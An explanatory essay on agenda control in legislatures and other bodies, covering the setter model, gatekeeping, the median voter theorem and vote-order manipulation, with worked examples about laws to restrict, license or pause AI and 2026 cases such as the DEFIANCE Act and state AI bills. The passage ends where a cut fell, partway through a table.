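# How agenda control shapes institutional decisions about deploying or restricting AI

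## What is agenda control?

Agenda control is the power to determine which proposals a body decides on, in what order, and what happens by default if none passes. Political scientists developed the idea mainly by studying committees and legislatures, where a person with one vote can greatly influence outcomes by choosing what gets voted on. The idea also applies to companies and international bodies, because they too follow procedures when making decisions, including whether to release, restrict or pause advanced AI.

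A bill before the US Congress in 2026 is a small example. The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes or shares sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images, often AI-generated) of them without their consent. The Senate passed it in January with no objection, but the House has not voted. Paris Hilton, who has said that more than 100,000 such images of her exist online, went to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Mike Johnson, who as Speaker largely controls what reaches the House floor, had told The Independent that he was "certainly in favor of it." The bill's lead sponsor in the House, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, blames the chair of the Judiciary Committee for the delay. Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It* relays a different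 explanation from people working on the bill, who told Politico that Republicans did not want to hand a win to a possible presidential candidate.

The House would probably have passed the DEFIANCE Act, but nobody has counted the votes. LegisLetter's tracking page *H.R. 3562* lists 53 cosponsors for the House version, 27 Democrats and 26 Republicans, while a majority of the full House is 218. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) found public statements from only eight of the 533 sitting members of Congress, all in favor. The one congressional critic it cites, Senator Cynthia Lummis, objected in 2024 that an earlier version was too broad. The House majority is therefore an inference from the lack of opposition in the Senate, sponsorship by both parties and very little recorded opposition elsewhere. This difficulty is inherent in studying agenda control, because a vote that never happens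 leaves no count to prove what the result would have been.

### The four powers

Agenda control consists of four powers, and different people may hold them.

Proposal power is the right to choose the text that others accept or reject. Its value depends on whether they can change the text first. Members can amend a proposal before the final vote under an open rule, but can only accept or reject it as written under a closed rule. In the US House, the majority party sets the rule for each bill, and closed rules have become normal. Staff of the House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) counted 95 measures that came up under closed rules in 2025, more than four in five. The staff wrote for the minority party, which objects to closed rules, but anyone can check their count against the published rules.

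Gatekeeping is the power to stop a matter from reaching a vote. In 2024 and again in 2025, the Connecticut Senate passed a bill regulating how businesses use AI, and both times House Speaker Matt Ritter declined to call it after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, CT Mirror (2025) reported. In 2026 Lamont made a deal with the bill's author, Senator James Maroney, and the House then passed an AI bill by 131 to 17, CT Mirror reported. That vote doesn't prove that a majority had supported the earlier versions, because the text had changed. According to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*, Maroney had moved away from broad rules against algorithmic discrimination in employment, healthcare and housing, and had cut, at the request of the governor's office, a requirement that employers explain adverse decisions. Gatekeeping can therefore change a bill as well as delay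 it, and here it gave a governor with no vote in either chamber a say over the wording.

Agenda control is rarely absolute. Members of the US House can force a vote over the Speaker's objection with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. By May 2026 they had done this eight times in the current Congress, a record according to Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026). Only one of the eight efforts had produced a law.

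Whoever sets the order of votes decides which options are compared and when. This power matters most where there is a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the order alone can then determine the winner. Order also matters because floor time is short and bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so a leader who keeps delaying a bill can end up killing it without ever rejecting it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

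Agenda control also includes the power to set the default. For most bills the default is existing law, which the people voting did not choose. But people can also write defaults. Suppose one law lets a company release a new model unless a regulator objects within 60 days, and another forbids release unless the same regulator, with the same evidence, approves within 60 days. If the regulator is short of staff and does nothing, the company can release the model under the first law but not under the second.

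### Ideal points and the median voter

Judging how much any of these powers changes a result requires knowing what the body would have decided without them. The usual method is to place the options on a line. Each member has an ideal point, the option that member likes best, and likes other options less the further they are from it. The median voter is the member whose ideal point has half of the others on each side.

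Suppose a five-member body is choosing how strictly to limit AI, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a ban). Members 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are each named for their ideal point on the scale. A result near 3 might be a duty to publish safety tests, and one near 7 might be a requirement that a regulator approve each release. The default is 0, amendments are unrestricted, and Member 9 opens by proposing 8. In each vote, members back the option closer to their ideal point.

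| Text under debate | Amendment | Members for | Members against | Text after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 7, 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 7, 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1, 3 | 5, 7, 9 | 5 |

Once the text is at 5, no amendment can replace it, because Members 1, 3 and 5 vote down anything stricter and Members 5, 7 and 9 vote down anything looser. In the final vote, 5 beats the default of 0 by four to one, with only Member 1 preferring no limits. The opening proposal made no difference, since the amendments would also have led to 5 if Member 1 had opened with 2.

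Now take away the right to amend. Member 9's proposal of 8 goes straight to a vote against 0, Members 5, 7 and 9 find it the lesser evil, and it passes by three to two. The members are the same and so are their opinions, but the law is three points stricter. (How far a proposer can push this advantage is the subject of what theorists call the setter model.)

The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved the general result, now called the median voter theorem, in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948). If the options lie on a single line, the number of voters is odd, and each voter's preferences have a single peak, then the median voter's ideal point beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The proof is the argument just given about 5. The median voter and everyone below prefer the median to any option above it, and together they are a majority. The same holds in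 reverse for any option below. The theorem holds even if members don't dislike strictness and laxity equally. Member 3, for example, may find a 6 far worse than a 0.

Each condition matters, though. Preferences have a single peak when a member's liking falls steadily on both sides of the ideal point. Someone who wants a ban most, no law second, and a licensing scheme least (because licenses might entrench the biggest companies) breaks that condition, and a few such members can produce a majority cycle. A second dimension can also produce a cycle. If the five members must also decide whether states may keep their own AI laws, usually no package beats all the others. If the body needed four votes out of five to act, instead of a simple majority, any default from 3 to 7 would survive, since Member 3 would block a move up and Member 7 would block a move down.

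Agenda control removes the condition of free amendment. Black's theorem guarantees that 5 would beat any rival in a head-to-head vote, but not that anyone will be allowed to propose it.

Real AI bills don't fit well on a single line. Connecticut's 2026 act ran to 71 pages and covered companion chatbots, hiring software, whistleblowers and a state AI academy. The median outcome is also not necessarily the morally right one, because the method counts every member equally, regardless of how much they care or know. But the median is a useful benchmark. If a body whose median is 5 adopts 8 or keeps 0, something other than the spread of its members' opinions produced that result, and the agenda is worth examining.

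### Public attention is something else

"Agenda-setting" has a second meaning, which is more common outside political theory. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the issues these voters ranked as most important with those covered most in the newspapers, magazines and television news available there, including national outlets, and the two rankings matched almost perfectly. An agenda in this sense is a list of the issues people are thinking about, whereas formal agenda control is the right, under a body's rules, to decide what that body votes on.

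A matter can get plenty of attention without getting a vote. The DEFIANCE Act, for example, has had a celebrity campaigner, national news coverage and, as Semblen notes, the public backing of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Attention may still influence the people who hold formal power, but it is hard to tell when it has. In April 2026 Sam Garrison, then in line to become Speaker of the Florida House, wanted to leave AI rules to the federal government. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reported that by November he was Speaker and was urging the chamber to treat the dangers of AI with urgency. Public worry could explain the change, but so could another half-year without a federal law.

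### Keeping issues out as a form of power

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a conflict depends on who gets drawn into it. The losing side in a private conflict wants to involve outsiders, while the winning side wants to keep it private. Institutions affect which conflicts become public. Schattschneider wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out," and institutions' rules and habits do this by making some conflicts easy to raise and others nearly impossible.

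Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used this idea to criticize how their colleagues measured power. Robert Dahl had studied power in New Haven by asking who got their way when the city made important decisions. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz replied that this method captures only one of two ways people exercise power. People also exercise it by limiting the political process to questions that are harmless to them. Their example was a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits silent, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal, expects to be alone, or thinks the attempt is hopeless. There is no vote and no defeat, so a researcher who reads the minutes will find no sign of power.

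Something similar happened in Florida's House in 2026. In March, the state Senate passed Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights," which would have restricted companion chatbots for minors, with two votes against. Speaker Daniel Perez would not bring it to the House floor (Caputo, 2026, *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*). DeSantis put AI on the call for a special session in April, and the Senate voted 37 to 1 in favor. DeSantis complained that no House member had filed a bill, according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). Members may have agreed with Perez that AI was a federal matter, or they may have seen no point in filing a bill that he had already promised to ignore. The lack of a House bill is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is correct.

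Critics of Bachrach and Baratz objected that a researcher cannot observe a non-event and may see suppression wherever an expected issue fails to appear. The best reply was to compare similar places. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) examined two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air ordinance in 1949, while Gary, where a single company dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel's reputation for power had kept the issue off Gary's agenda with hardly any visible effort by the company. Researchers can also compare an institution before and after its gatekeeper changes, though this comparison is imperfect. Florida has a new Speaker, for example, but many members are also new because the state has just held an election. Daniel Carpenter's later work on "agenda democracy" is instead about how ordinary citizens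 can get issues onto the agenda.

### Which AI decisions, and who takes them

Four kinds of decision are at stake. The company that built a new model mostly decides whether to release it, in practice through its executives and sometimes its board. Legislatures and regulators, including the US Congress, state legislatures and the institutions of the European Union, set restrictions. In September 2026 US senators were working on or about to introduce a "kill switch" bill, an AI safety bill and a proposed ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported no timetable for a vote on any of them. One company or government can pause its own work, but a general pause would need several governments to agree, through a treaty, a summit or direct talks. Legislatures and courts decide the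 legal status of AI systems, such as whether one could own property or bring a lawsuit, but a court can rule only if somebody brings a case.

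## How does the power to propose or block change a result?

When the five-member body lost the right to amend, Member 9 got a limit of 8 adopted even though the median member preferred 5, and could have asked for more. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much a proposer in this position can get, which depends heavily on what happens if the proposal fails.

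### The setter model

The model has one proposer, the agenda setter, and a group of voters. The setter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Voters can't amend it, and nobody else can propose an alternative. If a majority votes yes, the proposal takes effect. Otherwise the default does. The law has already fixed the default, so the setter can't change it. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows what the voters want, that everyone votes, and that an indifferent voter votes yes.

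Write q for the default, m for the median voter's ideal point and x for the proposal, and suppose that q is below m. Suppose also that preferences are symmetric, so that a voter minds a result two points too strict exactly as much as one two points too lax. Each voter then picks whichever of q and x is closer. If x is above q, everyone whose ideal point is above the halfway mark between them votes yes, and everyone below it votes no. The proposal passes as long as the median voter isn't below the halfway mark:

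(q + x) / 2 ≤ m, which is the same as x ≤ 2m − q

A proposal below the default, q, fails because the median voter and everyone above the median prefer q. A majority accepts any proposal from q to 2m − q, where m is the median voter's preferred position. The upper limit is as far above m as q is below it.

The setter chooses the point in that range closest to their own ideal point. A setter whose ideal point is inside the range gets it. One who wants more than 2m − q gets 2m − q, and one who wants less than q does best by proposing nothing. If the default is above the median, the range runs from 2m − q up to q, and the last two cases are reversed.

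In the next case, a chair runs the five-member body under a closed rule. The chair is either Member 9, who is strict, or Member 1, who is lenient. The median is still 5.

| Default | What a majority accepts | Result under the strict chair | Result under the lenient chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limits) | 0 to 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 (no release without approval) | 0 to 10 | 9 | 1 |

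When the default is 0, replacing the chair moves the law by eight points, even though nobody's opinion has changed. This happens because Member 5's ideal point is five points from no limits but only four from a 9, so Member 5 votes for the 9. When the default is 4, Member 5 is only one point from the ideal and will refuse anything stricter than 6. Member 5 is indifferent at exactly 6, so a careful chair would offer 5.9. The lenient chair can't loosen a default of 4, because Members 5, 7 and 9 would vote against it.

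A strict default doesn't guarantee strict rules. In the bottom row, the default is 10, so companies can release nothing until the body agrees on terms. The lenient chair still proposes 1, and it passes three to two. Member 5 accepts it because 1 is four points from their preferred position, while a ban is five points away.

The default determines which side loses less by waiting, since inaction permits release at 0 and forbids it at 10. If nothing is done, the lenient chair loses one point in the first row of the table and nine points in the last. Bills that require approval before release would therefore shift the pressure to make a proposal from people who want more limits, who face it under most current law, to people who want fewer.

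### Why a bad default helps the proposer

Romer and Rosenthal had public spending in mind. Their setter is someone like a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. For that setter, they proved that lowering a default that is already below the median can never lower the approved budget, and will often raise it. The proof needs only single-peaked preferences, without the symmetry. A voter who prefers a large budget to a middling one will also prefer it to a tiny one, so a proposal loses no votes when the alternative gets worse. (Without symmetry the simple formula no longer holds, and the voter whose support the setter needs may not be the median.)

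In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. If voters can choose only between the department's plan and the bridge they have, they will pay more for a new bridge when the old one is in worse condition. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one, provided the old one is worth replacing.

Voters may therefore be better off if the setter can impose some spending without asking them, a result that Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse. In the five-member body with the strict chair, a default of 0 produces an outcome of 9, while a default of 4 produces a 6, which every member except the chair prefers. Those four members would gain from a rule that imposed a limit of 4 without a vote, because the chair could no longer threaten them with a default of 0.

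Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to "sunset" laws, under which programs end unless legislators renew them. Congress was then considering a bill to control spending by reviewing federal programs from zero every five years. They argued that if most members want to keep a program, the threat of losing all funding could instead help its agency get a bigger budget. Similarly, if an AI safety law has an expiry date and most members dread letting it lapse, whoever drafts the renewal could attach many other provisions to it.

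### Blocking a bill that others could amend

Under an open rule, the chair loses most of this power. Members will amend any bill to 5, whoever drafted it, so the chair can only decide whether to release one. Suppose the default is 0 and Member 1 is the chair. Releasing a bill leads to 5, which is four points from Member 1's ideal point, while blocking it leaves the default of 0, which is one point away. Member 1 therefore blocks the bill, and the body still has no limits even though four of its five members prefer 5.

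A chair will block whenever the default is closer to the chair's ideal point than the median is. A lenient chair with an ideal point of 3 would therefore let the bill out here, because the default is three points away and the median is only two. Supporters of regulation may also block. If the default were 10, Member 1 would let the bill out, but Member 9 would block it to protect a ban that the other four want to replace.

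Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay developed this theory of gatekeeping in 1983 by asking what a committee does when it anticipates amendments. It may block a bill it likes because it knows it will dislike the amended version. For example, Member 1 would be happy to pass a 1, and all five members prefer 1 to 0. They would get 1 under a closed rule, but they get 0 under an open rule because the other members can't credibly promise not to amend the bill. The right to amend usually protects the median member from the chair, but here it leaves everyone worse off.

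Leaders of the US House rarely face Member 1's dilemma, because they choose both the bill and the rule for amending it. They have allowed essentially no open amendment for a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills*.

In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) asked why a chamber lets a committee block a bill that most members want, even though House members can use a discharge petition to force the bill to the floor. The usual answer was that members defer to each other's committees in exchange for the same deference. Shepsle and Weingast found this too vague to explain why members so seldom broke the bargain despite the temptation to do so.

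Shepsle and Weingast argued that committees got a second chance to block a bill. When the House and Senate passed different versions, a conference committee negotiated a common text, which each chamber could then only accept or reject. Members of the committee that had handled the bill filled nearly all the seats. Shepsle and Weingast counted conferees from 1981 to 1983 and found no category with more than three from outside the relevant committees, though the largest category had 399 people. Forcing a bill out of a hostile committee was therefore often pointless, since the same people could kill it in conference.

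A late veto also changes what members do earlier. Suppose Member 1 can veto the final text, with a default of 0 and an open rule. Member 1 will accept anything between 0 and 2, since all of it is at least as good to Member 1 as no limits. The others would like to amend the bill to 5, but they know Member 1 would veto that and leave them with 0. They therefore settle just below 2, say at 1.9, and Member 1 accepts it. An observer might mistake this for deference to the chair's expertise.

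This example also illustrates the main objection to gatekeeping theory. The chair produces 0 by blocking the bill at the start, but Member 1 would be slightly better off at 1.9, and everyone else would be much better off. *Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2005) showed more generally that giving an actor a pure gatekeeping right is worse, judged by what all the members would prefer, than giving the same actor an ordinary veto at the end. A body that writes its own rules therefore has little reason to choose gatekeeping. After surveying government institutions, Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel concluded that written rights to keep a matter from a vote, with no way around them, are rare or nonexistent, even though political scientists often include them in models.

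The objection is right about written rules, but blocking still matters. The DEFIANCE Act, for example, is still waiting for a vote that a discharge petition could force. The Speaker and the committee chairs can make the majority go to some trouble, and risk annoying its own leaders, before it gets its way. That is often enough to stop a bill, though it may work less often than it used to. Shepsle and Weingast wrote that discharged bills almost never became law, but three recent ones have, including the act that required the release of the Jeffrey Epstein files, according to Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule*.

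### School budgets in Oregon

Testing the setter model requires a place where one body makes the proposals, voters can only say yes or no, and the default varies for reasons unrelated to what voters want today. Romer and Rosenthal found one in Oregon. Each school district could raise a default amount every year without a referendum, but needed one to spend more. State law set the default with a formula that school boards couldn't change, starting from the district's spending in 1916 and adding 6% a year. Districts that had spent heavily in 1916 had a large default sixty years later, while many others had a default of zero or close to it.

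School districts with a low default budget, the one that applies if voters reject the board's proposal, spent more than otherwise similar districts with a higher one. This is what we would expect if boards pushed for the largest budget they could get. If they had given the median voter what he wanted, the default shouldn't have mattered. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) summarizes the estimates. Districts where the default was too low to keep the schools open spent about 15% more per student than those where it was just high enough. Districts that held no referendum, such as Portland, where the default was usually high enough to make one unnecessary, spent over 99% of what they could without a vote. If those boards had been following the median voter, at least some should have stopped well short of the limit.

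*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports that schools in some Oregon districts closed for several months after voters repeatedly rejected the budget. Oregon let school boards return to the voters several times a year. Of the 111 districts in the sample that held budget votes in 1971, 69 passed a budget on the first attempt, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth.

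Those defeats don't fit the simplest version of the model, in which the setter knows exactly how much spending voters will accept and never loses. Boards lose partly because they don't know who will turn out. A board with several attempts can also start with a high proposal, hope for a favorable turnout, and lower the proposal if it loses. But Ladha and colleagues found no sign that boards learned anything about voters' preferences from a defeat. They also estimated that voters overlooked some of the state aid their district would get regardless of the vote. This helped the setter, because voters thought the default was worse than it was and approved more spending.

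Comparing districts has a weakness, because places that spent little in 1916 may have differed in other ways too, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured, such as income. Oregon later changed the default. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed every district at least the previous year's spending in dollars if its referendum failed. Boards still made the proposals and voters still approved or rejected them, but boards could no longer threaten to close the schools. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited boards' ability to use a bad default to win approval for relatively large budgets. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied votes from 1981 to 1986, shortly before the change, and found that large districts were still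 using low defaults and implied closures to get more than voters wanted.

This is the best evidence in the Oregon work, because the change in the default came from outside and applied to the same districts. The evidence is imperfect because the change happened across the whole state at once, and other things may have changed in those years. A safety net of this kind also doesn't bring spending back to what the median voter wants. If a board had already pushed its budget above that level, that budget became the new default, and voters couldn't propose a lower one.

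### School budgets in New York

New York had a milder default. Every school district outside the cities had to hold a budget referendum, but if the budget failed, the board could adopt a "contingency" budget that kept the schools running, though it might have to drop things like sports matches against other schools. Romer and colleagues studied 544 of these districts in the 1975–76 school year.

Voters rejected 142 of the 544 first proposals. Of those 142 districts, 120 tried again, and 65 succeeded on the second attempt. Sixty districts eventually went on contingency budgets, but they did not spend noticeably less than the others. This is roughly what the setter model implies when defaults are scattered around the median. A board with a default slightly above the median keeps the default, and a board with one slightly below gets slightly more than the median, so the two spend nearly the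 same amount.

Because spending looked so similar, Romer and colleagues examined the votes. A board that asks for as much as it can get should win or lose narrowly, since a comfortable win means it could have asked for more. A board that offers the median voter's ideal budget should usually win easily. Budgets in small districts tended to pass by overwhelming margins, while the yes vote in large districts averaged close to 50%. Romer and colleagues estimated that 65% of voters would approve in a district with 500 students, 50% in one with about 6,900, and under 44% in one with 20,000. A district of 10,000 students also spent nearly 10% more per student than a similar one of 1,000.

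Romer and colleagues think big districts in New York behaved more like the model's budget-maximizers, which could explain their closer votes. But big districts also have more varied voters, which makes votes closer even when the board proposes what the median voter wants. They could not fully separate these explanations statistically, but they concluded that variety among voters probably accounted for more of the effect of district size on the vote. New York is therefore weaker evidence than Oregon that boards exploited their position, though it clearly shows that voters punished high proposals. In a typical district, asking for 11% more turned an expected win with 53% of the vote into a narrow loss.

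Both states are also unusually simple cases. A school budget is a single number and everyone knows what happens if the vote fails, which is true of almost no AI bill.

### Do majority parties keep bills off the floor?

Unlike school boards, which put something to a vote every year, legislative leaders can refuse to hold a vote, leaving none to study. The best-known way around this problem is to look at the bills that passed. A party is "rolled" when a bill passes even though most of the party's members voted against it. If the majority party's leaders control which bills reach the floor, their party should almost never be rolled, because they would have blocked those bills. In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins (2005) argue that the majority party in the US House has controlled the agenda like a cartel since 1890. Later data fit this argument. The online chapter *Describing the Data*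 counts just 41 majority rolls in the House between 1991 and 2018, or 0.6% of votes on final passage.

Keith Krehbiel, a critic of gatekeeping theory, doubts that low roll rates show that a party controls the agenda. Kistner and Shor (2025), in *Opening the Gates*, quote a question he raised in 2007 about whether something else could explain them. The five-member body shows that something else could. Suppose that Members 3, 5, 7 and 9 form the majority party, nobody can block anything, and amendments move every bill to 5. A bill that passes has at most two votes against it, which is not a majority of the party's four members. The party is therefore never rolled, even though it has no agenda control. Member 1, the only member of the minority party, is rolled whenever the default is below 5.

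Most real majorities are smaller than four out of five, which makes Krehbiel's explanation harder to sustain. If only Members 5, 7 and 9 belonged to the majority party, then without gatekeeping it would be rolled whenever the default was between 5 and 9. A roll rate near zero would require either a gatekeeper or few defaults in that range. Roll-call records don't show where the defaults are, so a low roll rate is consistent with party gatekeeping but can't prove it.

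Voting records don't show how members of Congress would have voted on bills that never reached the floor, so *Bill Text and Agenda Control in the US Congress* (Ballard 2022) estimates those votes. Andrew Ballard used a language-processing algorithm to convert the text of each bill introduced in the House and Senate between 1994 and 2016 into a set of numbers. He then trained a statistical model on the bills that had reached the floor to predict each member's vote from the text, and applied it to the bills that hadn't. He found strong evidence that the majority party blocked bills it disliked in both chambers. "If the majority doesn't like something," he told his university, "it is really unlikely that's going to see the floor" (American University's *SPA Professor Examines Agenda Control in House and Senate*). Bills that the majority party liked were much more likely to get a vote in the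 House than in the Senate, where leaders usually need 60 votes to move a bill forward.

Ballard's estimates improve on roll rates because they cover bills that leaders may have kept from a vote. But the model behind them learned from bills that leaders chose to bring to a vote, so it may be less accurate for the others. Some bills that the majority party dislikes would also have lost anyway, so keeping them off the floor saved time but didn't change the result. The bills that best show agenda control changing a result are those that most of the majority party opposes but most of the chamber would pass.

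Evidence from state legislatures is mixed. In *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*, Thieme (2021) found evidence that parties acted as gatekeepers in the Iowa House and the Wisconsin Assembly, but he could not distinguish party gatekeeping from nonpartisan gatekeeping in the other cases. Shor and Kistner (2024) found that Republican majorities in state legislatures are rolled, meaning that a bill passes despite opposition from most of their members, about four times as often as Democratic majorities. The gap appears even within the same institutions, so differences in rules can't explain all of it. Either Republican leaders use their blocking power less, or their members disagree with each other more often about bills that Democrats support.

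## How does the order of votes change a result?

Leaders who can't keep a proposal off the floor may still decide which alternatives it is voted against, and when. This power matters little if the options lie on a single line and members can amend freely, because the median member's preferred option beats every rival in any order. It can matter a great deal when there is a majority cycle.

### A cycle over pausing AI

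Suppose a legislature is choosing among a pause on training more powerful AI models (P), a licensing scheme (L) and voluntary rules (V). It has three groups of equal size, so any two make a majority.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause group | P | L | V |
| Licensing group | L | V | P |
| Voluntary group | V | P | L |

Each of these rankings is defensible. The voluntary group, for example, may prefer a pause to licensing because a pause would end, while a licensing agency would be permanent. But two groups prefer P to L, two prefer L to V, and two prefer V to P, so whatever the legislature adopts, there is another option that two-thirds of its members prefer.

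The chair puts two options to a vote, then puts the winner against the third. Sincere voters pick the option they prefer in each vote. If L faces V first, L wins and then loses to P. The option that enters last always wins, because the one option that could beat it has already lost.

Strategic voters look ahead to the final result. In the same order of votes, they see that P would beat L in the final vote but lose to V, so the opening vote between L and V effectively decides whether P or V wins. The licensing group likes L best, but it votes for V because a win for L would lead to P, its worst option. V wins the opening vote with the support of the licensing and voluntary groups, and the same two groups then choose it over P.

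| Order of votes | Result with sincere voters | Result with strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| L against V, winner against P | P | V |
| P against L, winner against V | V | L |
| P against V, winner against L | L | P |

The chair can get any of the three options whether members vote sincerely or strategically, but the order that works depends on which they do. A chair who misjudges this can end up with a bad result. For example, a chair from the pause group who expects sincere voting will put P last. If the members vote strategically instead, the result is V, the option the chair likes least.

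If voters ranked three options at random, three voters would produce a cycle only once in 18 times, and a very large electorate only about once in 11. Cycles become likelier with more options and rarer when voters share ways of seeing an issue. William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that cycles and manipulation leave majority decisions with little meaning. Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's historical cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that nearly all of the supposed cycles were mistakes. The dispute is hard to settle because legislatures record votes, not rankings, so historians have to guess how members would have chosen between options that were never put to a vote against each other.

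### McKelvey's theorem

A chair facing P, L and V can reach only three results. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that a chair can reach far more when options differ on two or more dimensions. His theorem assumes that members vote sincerely, that each prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal point, and that every option would lose a majority vote to some other option. Under those conditions, a chair who controls the agenda can start at any option and reach any other through a series of majority votes.

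Suppose three members must decide how many days a company must wait before releasing a new model and how large the regulator's yearly budget should be. Member A wants 14 days and $8 million, Member B wants 26 days and $8 million, and Member C wants 20 days and $20 million. Each member prefers proposals closer to their ideal point in straight-line distance, counting one day as much as $1 million. The chair makes three proposals in turn.

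| Text | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance | Who preferred it to the previous text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days, $12 million (default) | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8.0 | |
| 20 days, $5 million | 6.7 | 6.7 | 15.0 | A and B |
| 31 days, $11 million | 17.3 | 5.8 | 14.2 | B and C |
| 7 days, $23 million | 16.6 | 24.2 | 13.3 | A and C |

Three members can pass every proposal by two to one and still all end up further from what they want than when they started. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended this result well beyond preferences based on distance. He noted that a chair can generally design an agenda that leads to virtually any outcome, including outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative.

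The main exception is a body in which one member's ideal point sits in the middle and the other members' ideal points form pairs directly opposite each other around it. That middle point then beats every alternative. This arrangement is rare, and a slight shift in one member's ideal point can destroy it.

The theorem proves that a path exists, but not that a chair could follow it. The chair in the example has to know all three ideal points, be the only person making proposals, and stop the voting at the right moment. If anyone could propose going back to 20 days and $12 million, all three members would agree, so one vote would undo the three that moved the result away from the center. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that it is generally much easier to move a body toward the center of its members' opinions than away from it. They therefore expected plausible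 agendas to end somewhere in the central area.

### Replies from Shepsle and Weingast

McKelvey's theorem doesn't explain why real legislatures don't keep moving from one policy to another. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Kenneth Shepsle (1979) looked for an explanation in their rules, such as a rule that members vote on one dimension at a time. If the three members vote on the waiting period and the budget separately, they settle on the median for each, 20 days and $8 million, and no further amendment to either number can pass.

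The result is stable only because of the rule. Members A and C would both prefer 18 days and $10 million, but nobody may propose changing both numbers together. Shepsle and Barry Weingast developed this idea in 1981 and called it "structure-induced equilibrium." Riker objected that members who keep losing under a rule have a reason to change it, so the cycle could reappear as a fight about procedure. That is possible, but a rule applies to many future issues, and members who can't predict which side they will be on have less reason to overturn it.

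Shepsle and Weingast's reply of 1984 dealt with the voters instead. They asked what a chair can achieve by announcing the full list of proposals in advance when the members are strategic. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, restate the answer in terms of steps. The chair can get an option that a majority prefers to the default, or one that a majority prefers to something that itself beats the default. Anything further away is out of reach. (In the technical vocabulary, the default "covers" those other options.)

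The chair can get an option two steps from the default passed by scheduling the intermediate option after it. Members who would rather keep the default know that if they reject the chair's proposal, the intermediate option will pass instead. This works only once, so strategic members who start at 20 days and $12 million would never end up at 7 days and $23 million under a list fixed in advance. McKelvey showed in 1986 that a chair using such a list can hardly move the policy if the members' ideal points are close together.

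### A setter who adapts

Few chairs have to publish every proposal before the first vote, so they usually see what passes before deciding what to offer next. Ali and colleagues asked whether this flexibility helps an agenda setter facing strategic voters. It might not, because a setter who can change plans can't make binding threats.

Their example has four policies and can arise with only three voters. The setter makes all the proposals but has no vote.

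| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z, the setter's least favorite policy. In each round she proposes a policy, the voters choose between it and the current default, and the winner becomes the next default. The winner of the last round takes effect. Majorities prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x. But all three voters prefer z to w, so a direct proposal to replace z with w would lose unanimously.

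If the setter had to fix her list in advance, the best she could get would be x. She would schedule x and then y, and a majority would accept x to avoid y. She couldn't get w, because w loses to both z and y, and only y beats z.

Working backward from the final round shows what an adaptable setter can get. The table gives the final result for each current default and number of rounds remaining.

| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
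|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

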